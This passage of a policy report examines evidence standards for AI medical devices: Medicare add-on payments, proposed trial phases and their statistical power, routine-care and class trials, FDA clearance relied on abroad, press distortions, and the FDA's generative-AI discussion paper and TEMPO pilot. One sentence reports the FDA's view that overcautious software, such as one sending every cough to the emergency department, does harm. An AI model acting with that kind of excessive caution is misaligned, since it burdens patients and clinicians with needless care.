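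The add-on for hospital stays could bring a hospital up to $1,040 per case for using Viz.ai's stroke alert, according to *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*. *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* reports that, for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a hospital can receive up to $137.53 each time it uses Aidoc's BriefCase to flag urgent findings on body CT scans. CMS set that maximum at 65 percent of the product's average cost, which implies a cost of about $212 per case. If an outcome trial cost $5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, Aidoc would need all its revenue from nearly 24,000 cases to cover it. A start-up with two hospital customers could not reach that volume, though a large company could.

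BriefCase did not have to show that it improves care to qualify for add-on payments. It used an exemption for Breakthrough Devices, a status the FDA gives to devices it considers potentially transformative. This exemption has become the main route to add-on payments. *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments*, in Becker's, reports that 16 of the 19 add-on payments CMS newly approved for fiscal 2027 came through it, at a projected cost of about $418 million. These figures include devices without AI.

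On 31 July 2026 CMS released a rule that ends the exemption. Companies that apply for add-on payments from fiscal 2028 onward will have to show "substantial clinical improvement". Products that had Breakthrough status by 30 September 2026 can still use the exemption for fiscal 2028 and 2029 if the FDA authorizes them by 1 May 2028. Products already approved keep their payments.

MedPAC (2026) supported the change, arguing that Medicare should not pay more for technology that nobody has shown to be better. ACC (2026), the American College of Cardiology, urged CMS to keep the exemption, saying its repeal would stifle innovation and restrict patients' access. Manufacturers objected to the timing. Becker's explains that a product counts as new for only two or three years, and a company with a 510(k) clearance may have no clinical trial data when that period begins. It would have to run a study,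 publish it and win the add-on before the period ended.

That objection is serious for some products, since MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its results on interval cancers. But the Taiwanese ECG trial counted deaths within 90 days, so a company whose product affects sick hospital patients could get results in time. CMS also replied that it accepts many kinds of evidence and that hospitals can still use a product without an add-on payment, because Medicare's ordinary payment covers it.

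The new requirement may prove much weaker than the one Abulibdeh and colleagues want. CMS counts a substantial improvement in "the diagnosis or treatment" of Medicare patients, so a company might qualify by showing that its software finds more disease, without measuring what happens to patients afterwards.

Outpatient payment is less settled. In July 2026 CMS proposed moving all separately paid software codes into payment groups based purely on cost, which Becker's described as the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for such products (*CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*). One difficulty is that some hospitals pay per click while others buy licenses or subscriptions, which makes the cost of a single use hard to determine (news story in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP*, 2026). The proposal did not tie payment to outcomes,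 though CMS mentioned doing so in the long run and MedPAC encouraged it to consider products' effects on clinical outcomes. The agency promised a more developed plan the following year, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026). CMS finalized the wider outpatient rule on 3 November (Muoio, 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*), but it is unclear whether the software provisions changed.

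congress.wiki's *Health Tech Investment Act* summarizes a November 2025 bill in Congress that would instead have Medicare pay separately for FDA-authorized AI software in outpatient departments and set the amount from the makers' own cost data. Clearance would then bring payment, and more expensive products would earn more. MedPAC has warned that cost criteria for new technology in hospital stays already encourage companies to raise their prices.

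### The three stages

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a sequence of studies loosely modeled on drug development:

| Stage | Timing | What the company would do | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | Before clearance | Test the device on existing data from diverse patients and report their demographics | Not specified |
| Phase 1 | Around clearance | Study safety and usability prospectively in everyday care, at one or more sites | 500 people |
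| Phase 2 | After clearance | Run a trial of patient outcomes at several centers, with planned subgroup analyses | 2,000 people |

Phase 0 would change less than the paper suggests, because the FDA already expects accuracy data for most imaging software. The paper presents Phase 0 as a remedy for the lack of any evidence standard before clearance, and supports this with the figure that 97.5 percent of devices have no registered prospective trial. That figure doesn't show how many devices were tested retrospectively. The compulsory demographic reporting would be new and worth having, because FDA summaries rarely describe the test group and a company that already has the data can report it at little cost.

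Phase 1 would catch problems that tests on stored scans cannot, such as an alert that doctors find confusing or ignore. Its timing, "around clearance," is vague. Every product would have to wait for its study if that means before clearance, and the FDA would need some way to make companies finish the study if it means after.

Phase 2 has the same difficulty. Running the outcome trial after clearance avoids delaying useful products, but the paper sets no deadline and does not explain what should happen to a device whose trial fails or is never finished. Hospitals may also be unwilling by then to do without the device, as the Houston stroke researchers found.

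It is also unclear how many devices the plan covers. The paper's conclusion calls on the FDA to require registration of prospective trials for all class II and III AI devices before clearance, and the authors told AuntMinnie that this would be the most immediate change the agency could make. Nearly all AI devices are in class II. The rule might only make companies register trials they already intend to run, which would cost almost nothing and make failed trials harder to hide. Or it might require a trial for every device, including MRI scanners and image-processing tools. Separate Phase 2 trials for all 1,357 devices would need at least 2.7 million participants.

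### What 500 or 2,000 people can show

The authors defend the minimum of 500 as "the level at which the majority of current trials already fall short". About three-quarters of the 34 registered trials had 500 participants or fewer. This is a poor reason because the size of existing trials doesn't show what size is needed. The same reasoning would justify a minimum of 600 or 5,000.

A sample of 500 patients works reasonably well for some purposes. If none of the 500 suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 0.6 percent. If 50 of them have the disease and the software finds 45, its sensitivity is 90 percent, give or take about eight percentage points. But in a screening program where five people in 1,000 have cancer, a group of 500 would include only two or three cases, far too few to measure sensitivity.

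For an outcome trial, the necessary size depends on how common the outcome is and how much the device changes it. The standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the usual rate of the outcome, and p₂ is the rate with the device. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Suppose a device reduces deaths from 5 to 4 percent, which would be an excellent result for software. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,700 people per group and more than 13,000 in all.

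A trial of 2,000 people, with 1,000 in each group, would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting that benefit, so a device that saves lives would usually appear to have no effect.

| Usual rate of the outcome | People per group to detect a one-fifth reduction | With 1,000 per group, the rate must fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 5% | 6,700 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 3,200 | 6.5% |
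| 20% | 1,400 | 15.2% |

Two thousand participants might therefore be enough for a common outcome, such as readmission among very sick heart patients, but far too few for deaths in a screening program. Even the Taiwanese ECG trial, with eight times the proposed minimum, only just detected a reduction in deaths.

According to the paper, these trials would also detect differences between subgroups, which is even less realistic. If one in ten participants in a trial of HeartSift, the hypothetical heart failure program, belonged to a particular ethnic minority, the trial would have about 100 such patients on each side. If 10 percent of patients normally return to the hospital, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit among these patients only if their readmission rate fell from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

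A better rule would drop the fixed minimum. The company and the regulator would agree on the smallest benefit worth having, and the company would then recruit enough people to detect it. Some trials would need fewer than 2,000 people and others many more. Working out the number would also show when no affordable trial could detect the agreed benefit.

### Cheaper ways to get the evidence

Regulators could require outcome trials only for the devices that need them most. The FDA's risk classes are of little help in identifying them because nearly every AI device is in class II. The American Medical Association's finer scale, described in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, ranks products as assistive, augmentative or autonomous by how much they do without a clinician. But independence is only part of what matters. IDx-DR works on its own, yet it needs an outcome trial less than the Taiwanese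 alert, which only advises physicians. A more useful rule would require outcome trials only where doctors have no proven response to the software's output.

Trials can also cost much less when they are part of routine care. A hospital group that buys a stroke alert will probably install it at one site at a time. If the group randomizes the order and uses its ordinary records to count deaths and disability, it can run a randomized trial for little more than the cost of the analysis. TRICORDER covered more than 1.5 million patients by randomizing 205 practices.

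The drawback of randomizing whole hospitals is that patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so each additional patient adds less information. Even if only 1 percent of the variation in an outcome comes from differences between hospitals, a trial that randomizes 20 hospitals with 100 patients each, or 2,000 patients in total, is about as informative as one that randomizes 1,000 individual patients. Adding hospitals helps much more than adding patients at each hospital.

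Another possibility is one large trial for a class of similar devices, paid for jointly by their makers or by the public. The 48 randomized trials of polyp-detection software for colonoscopy had only about 800 patients each, and most measured detection. A single trial with all of those patients could have detected a reduction of about a quarter in an outcome that affects one person in 100.

A class trial would also stop competitors from waiting for each other. But the regulator would have to decide which products belong together, and the BriefCase family alone covers several conditions. Two stroke alerts with the same accuracy may differ in how promptly they reach the right doctor. A sensible compromise would be to let later products rely on the class trial if they match the accuracy shown in it and a small study like Phase 1 shows that doctors respond to them the same way.

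Monitoring after release is the cheapest option and the easiest to apply to everyone. Abulibdeh and colleagues recommend that hospitals and regulators watch for falling accuracy and for bias, and that each hospital keep a list of AI tools it has vetted, much as hospitals do with drugs. Monitoring would detect a device that stops working after a scanner upgrade. But it is a poor way to establish benefit, because a hospital where every doctor uses the software has no comparison group.

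Payment rules could achieve much of what a mandate would. CMS could pay the add-on for a few years while a company runs its trial, then stop if the trial fails or never appears. This wouldn't affect most scanners and measuring tools, since few of their makers seek extra payment for AI, and the burden would fall on companies that want public money for a claimed improvement. It would miss most products, because hospitals buy them from their own budgets. The FDA would still have to act on those that pose a real risk of harm, perhaps by writing outcome monitoring into the special controls for that type of device.

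Trials run in routine care and backed by payment seem best for most devices. They would produce better evidence than requiring 2,000 participants for every device, and they would cost less.

### FDA clearance abroad

Abulibdeh and colleagues also worry about patients outside the United States. They call FDA clearance a "de facto passport" that companies use to sell AI devices in poorer countries, where local testing is rare and regulators often lack the staff to assess the technology.

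The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The paper supports its claim that companies routinely use US authorization this way by citing a 2020 database of FDA-approved AI devices, which doesn't show how regulators in other countries use American decisions. It also cites a review of AI in the health systems of low- and middle-income countries, which found unreliable tools, poor adaptation to local ways of working and little information about training data. Those are good reasons to test locally, whether or not the tools had FDA clearance.

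The paper's main example is IBM's Watson for Oncology in India, China and Denmark, but Denmark is a rich country, and Watson may never have had FDA clearance. Better evidence would come from tracing a sample of the 1,357 devices to the countries where companies sell them, then checking what each regulator asked for and whether anyone tested the device there.

The concern doesn't depend on the passport claim, because even a device that is equally accurate everywhere can be much less useful in a new place. If a test has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, half of the people it flags have the disease where one patient in ten has it, but only about 8 percent do where one in 100 has it. A clinic with a single specialist could then spend most of the specialist's time on false alarms. Accuracy may also fall, as Google's researchers found when they had to reset their mammography software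 for new data within one national health service.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want the World Health Organization (WHO) to require local validation before companies sell these devices internationally. In its guidance, the WHO already stresses testing on representative outside data and stronger monitoring after release. But it can only recommend such rules, and national governments would have to enforce them.

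A strict rule could also do harm. In a district with no eye specialist, the alternative to an imported retinal scanner may be no examination at all, and requiring a local outcome trial could keep the device out for years. Testing the scanner on a few hundred local images with reliable diagnoses would reveal most accuracy failures within weeks. The health ministry would also need to check that patients with a positive result can get laser treatment, because even an accurate scanner would not save their sight without it.

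## How clinicians, companies and regulators have responded

Published reactions to the study came mainly from medical news outlets and clinicians, who largely accepted its conclusion. Two related FDA initiatives predate the study and so were not responses to it. The agency released a paper on generative AI the day before the study came out, and it had announced a pilot program on patient outcomes eight months earlier.

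### What clinicians concluded

2 Minute Medicine, a digest for clinicians, concluded that FDA authorization and clinical validation "answer different questions", so a hospital deciding whether to adopt an authorized algorithm also needs evidence from prospective studies. This conclusion would hold even if the true number of devices tested on patient outcomes were 10 or 30.

ASCO AI in Oncology applied the finding to cancer, where software may classify a tumor more accurately without improving the choice of treatment or extending patients' lives. It also warned that results from an academic center may not apply to community practices.

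Ashoo admits having assumed that a device must work if the FDA has cleared it, and believes that most clinicians assume the same. This admission is direct evidence of the confusion that Abulibdeh and colleagues describe, though one doctor's account is no substitute for a survey. The Medical Republic, an Australian newspaper for doctors, responded sarcastically in *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* ("Oh cool. Is this just how it is now?"). In a footnote, the newspaper also doubted that other countries still rely on FDA authorization as readily as the study suggests.

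The reports in AuntMinnie, TechTarget, HealthDay and The Medical Republic included no reply to the study from the FDA, a device maker or a radiology society, and quoted no outside critic of its method. Only TechTarget mentioned that the researchers found registered trials through links in FDA summaries, and it did not explain that such a search can miss later trials.

### The authors' advice to buyers

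Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that practices should put three questions to a vendor before buying an AI device:

- What are the trial's registration number and primary endpoint?
- Does the population in the validation study resemble ours?
- Who was excluded?

Suppose a hospital with many recent immigrants is considering HeartSift, the hypothetical heart failure program. With the registration number, the hospital can check whether the maker planned from the start to measure readmissions or chose that endpoint after seeing the results. The registry record also gives the entry criteria, so the hospital can see whether the trial left out people who don't speak English. It is harder to find out how well the software worked for particular groups, because only nine of the 34 registered trials reported any subgroup analysis.

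Most vendors will probably have no registration number, so the buyer will have to decide whether other evidence is good enough. An accuracy study in similar patients may be sufficient for software that detects a disease with a proven treatment.

Ashoo is stricter and tells doctors to ignore any sales pitch that lacks prospective data, patient-centered endpoints and validation in their own patient population. Taken literally, this rule would exclude nearly every device in the study, including retinal screening software that a clinic could reasonably buy on its accuracy alone. The paper's questions are more useful because they help a buyer compare imperfect products.

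epocrates argues that health systems have the most realistic influence in the near term, because they can keep lists of AI tools they have vetted. A hospital can do this without waiting for the FDA or Congress, but it needs people who can evaluate software. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers already examine AI tools closely. Small rural hospitals are less likely to have the staff, and they are among the places where Abulibdeh and colleagues consider the devices' performance least known.

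The study's team also told AuntMinnie that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". The agency receives reports from manufacturers and maintains MAUDE, a database of reported device malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The team said clinicians cannot read these sources, but anyone can search MAUDE online. Its reports can reveal a dangerous fault, but they can't show whether patients do better with a device than without it, so the team's complaint about the lack of public evidence of benefit is still valid.

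### How coverage changed the claim

Several reports altered the study's findings, usually by changing a few words.

| Source | What it stated | What the study or other evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnie | Most tools were not tested on patient outcomes "prior to regulatory clearance" | The study set no such time limit on trials |
| AuntMinnie | 62% of studies used small, homogeneous groups | 62% of the trials were observational |
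| HealthDay | Only three devices "have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness" | Three had a registered trial with a patient-centered primary endpoint |
| TechTarget | The study measured the gap among tools with 510(k) clearance | It covered all three routes to market |
| TechTarget | 1% of radiology devices had a prospective trial | 0.3% had a registered trial |
| Ashoo | Epic's sepsis tool is "FDA-cleared" | The tool is not on the FDA's list of decisions up to September 2025 |
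| Ashoo | Recalled devices caused enough harm to leave the market | A recall can be a correction, and the fault may have hurt nobody |

AuntMinnie's phrase about clearance misdescribes the definition used in the study but fits the study's search, which relied on summaries written before clearance.

HealthDay's wording is more misleading because "clinical effectiveness" is a broad term. A trial showing that doctors treat strokes faster with an alert is evidence of one kind of effectiveness but would not count toward the three. BlackDoctor's *AI Medical Devices Are Moving Faster Than Clinical Validation* contains the same sentence.

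The way the paper is written made some of these errors more likely. Its abstract gives the 62 percent figure in a sentence that also mentions small, homogeneous groups, so a reader can easily misread what the figure measures. Abulibdeh and colleagues never call Epic's program FDA-cleared, but they discuss it right after the recalls of FDA-cleared devices, so a reader could infer that it was.

Ashoo's description of the 510(k) route as "equivalent to filing paperwork" is also an exaggeration. The holds the FDA cited when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition show that reviewers check performance tests, even if they rarely ask about patient outcomes.

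### The FDA's paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content, such as text or images, in response to a request. The agency invited comments until 19 October. TechTarget reported on the discussion paper alongside the study but did not claim that either influenced the other. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper grew out of an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024.

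The paper has little bearing on the 1,357 devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics, though, mentions one borderline product, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in late December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, but a fixed protocol governs the medical part. More such products are coming, including features from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that would interpret chest X-rays and draft reports.

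The FDA stresses on the web page for its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. The page also leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that formal policy may be months or years away. Key guidance came several years after a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general.

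Under the FDA's proposal for judging risk, software is riskier the more harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Risk also rises as the software goes from giving information to directing someone to act, then to acting under a clinician's supervision, and then to acting alone.

Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, although the software only gives advice. Prescribing antibiotics autonomously for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

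A maker could not lower its product's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. Software for patients may count as riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also treat excessive caution as a failure, because a program that sends everyone with a cough to the emergency department does harm.

Nearly all AI devices are in class II, so this grid would separate devices that the existing classes group together. It would be a reasonable starting point for deciding which products need outcome trials. But Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to the existing classes or how much evidence each part would require.

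### Evidence before and after release

The FDA is considering an approach modeled on how doctors qualify. A company would first run its product through benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as recognizing emergencies, expressing uncertainty and calculating doses. One benchmark would compare performance across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy, which partly addresses the concern about subgroups raised in the study.

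The company would then confirm these results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics describes five methods, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

| Method | What the company does | Can the output change a real patient's care? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Runs the device on information from past patients | No |
| Shadow deployment | Runs it during ordinary care but hides the output | No |
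| Standardized patient interactions | Has trained actors play patients | No |
| Clinician adjudication | Has clinicians judge its output on real cases | Depends on the design |
| Prospective study | Studies patients from enrollment onward, sometimes in a randomized trial | Usually |

Only a prospective study is likely to show how the software affects patients' health, and the FDA expects that some devices would not need one. Shadow deployment is valuable because it tests the software on the hospital's current patients without putting them at risk. But if doctors never see HeartSift's warning, the test cannot show whether they would act on it.

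The comparison with doctors has some merit. New cardiologists can treat patients after examinations and supervised practice, without a randomized trial of each one, partly because the treatments they use have been tested in trials. The comparison is weaker for a device that produces a new kind of warning with no proven response. A bad program can also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals at once, far more than the one or two where a bad doctor works.

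The most contentious idea in the paper, which the FDA is considering, is to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. The monitoring options are to repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics favors this trade because a study before release tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, while monitoring continues as the software and patients change. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it sells its services to companies seeking FDA clearance, but its point about versions is sound. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) is more skeptical that the FDA will follow through. FDA guidance has long allowed companies to fill some gaps in PMA and De Novo applications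 with data collected after release, but Lenz's firm has found reviewers reluctant to agree to this. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority.

The trade would change less for patient outcomes than its supporters or critics might expect, because all three kinds of monitoring assess the software's output. A company could do all three for ten years without learning whether patients live longer or return to the hospital less often. To make up for missing evidence of benefit, monitoring would have to include some patient outcomes and a comparison group.

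### What commenters asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Provider groups wanted technology companies, rather than doctors, to answer for the safety and performance of AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

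This argument is strong for testing a product's accuracy, since the maker knows how it built the software and can compare results across customers. It is weaker for testing outcomes, because the maker needs the hospital's records to find out whether a patient died or came back.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers, supported the two-axis idea and asked for clearer criteria and worked examples. It wanted the evidence required to rise gradually with risk, because a sharp boundary would tempt companies to design products that fall just below it. It also opposed treating all software for patients as riskier, arguing that a tool that collects information for a later appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change in medication.

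The Chamber preferred measuring how well a device performs specific clinical tasks to certifying its general "competency". It asked the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment would provide good enough evidence to support a review. Task-specific testing would make results easier to interpret, but wider acceptance of shadow deployment would let more devices reach the market before anyone has seen how doctors respond to them.

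Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and warned that without FDA leadership, companies could face a patchwork of regulations.

Device makers had given their views more fully when the FDA asked earlier how to track the performance of AI devices in everyday use. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. AdvaMed, the industry's main lobby group, was among the groups that argued existing controls were sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

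The American Hospital Association suggested a compromise in which the FDA could streamline clearance for companies that submit detailed monitoring plans, 24x7 reported. This resembles the trade in the generative AI paper, but the association proposed it for AI devices generally, so it could affect products like those in the study.

Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its routes to market for the technology, while AdvaMed thought the agency's existing powers were adequate.

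### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA announced its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot on 8 December 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025). The pilot lets selected companies supply digital devices for chronic disease before the FDA has authorized them for that use. In return, the companies must collect data on the devices' performance and report it to the agency.

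TEMPO works with ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that started on 5 July 2026. Under ACCESS, Medicare pays care organizations recurring amounts based on measurable health results rather than the number of services, according to Mondaq. CMS monitors the organizations and publishes their results, adjusted for how ill their patients were, according to JD Supra's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins*. A device maker can join ACCESS itself or supply its product to another participant.

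The FDA plans to choose up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Two of the areas cover heart, kidney and metabolic disease at different stages, and the other two cover musculoskeletal conditions and behavioral health. Four companies were taking part by 8 September 2026, according to TechTarget. They included Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, and Cadence, which offers an AI-based care program. MedTech Dive also names Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone.

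A participating company can ask the FDA not to enforce its requirements for premarket authorization and for studies of unapproved devices. It can also ask for relief from the FDA's research rules on informed consent and ethics boards, according to Mondaq. The FDA acknowledges that it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. A company can later use its data to support an application for marketing authorization, Becaris Publishing notes.

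The data must relate to the device's intended use "to improve patient outcomes", but the pilot accepts a broader range of outcomes than the study did. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Dexcom Selected as First Manufacturer in FDA's Innovative Digital Health Outcomes Program*, the intended uses of Dexcom's program include lowering HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, in people with prediabetes. On a strict reading of the definitions that Abulibdeh and colleagues used, HbA1c is a surrogate, so a trial with it as the primary endpoint probably would not have raised their count of three.

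Data from a device's users also cannot show by themselves that the device caused an improvement. Suppose 100 people with prediabetes use a glucose sensor and 50 reach their blood sugar target within a year. If 40 would have reached it anyway through diet and exercise, the sensor helped only ten reach it, but a payment for each success would reward the care organization for all 50. CMS can adjust for how ill patients were, but its adjustments may not capture how motivated they were when they signed up.

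ACCESS nevertheless comes closer than ordinary Medicare payment to what Abulibdeh and colleagues want from insurers, because payment depends partly on patients' health. CMS and the FDA could learn much more, at little extra cost, by comparing TEMPO users with similar patients who received the same care without the device. The TEMPO pilot covers only chronic conditions, so it will produce little evidence about the radiology software that makes up most of the FDA's list.
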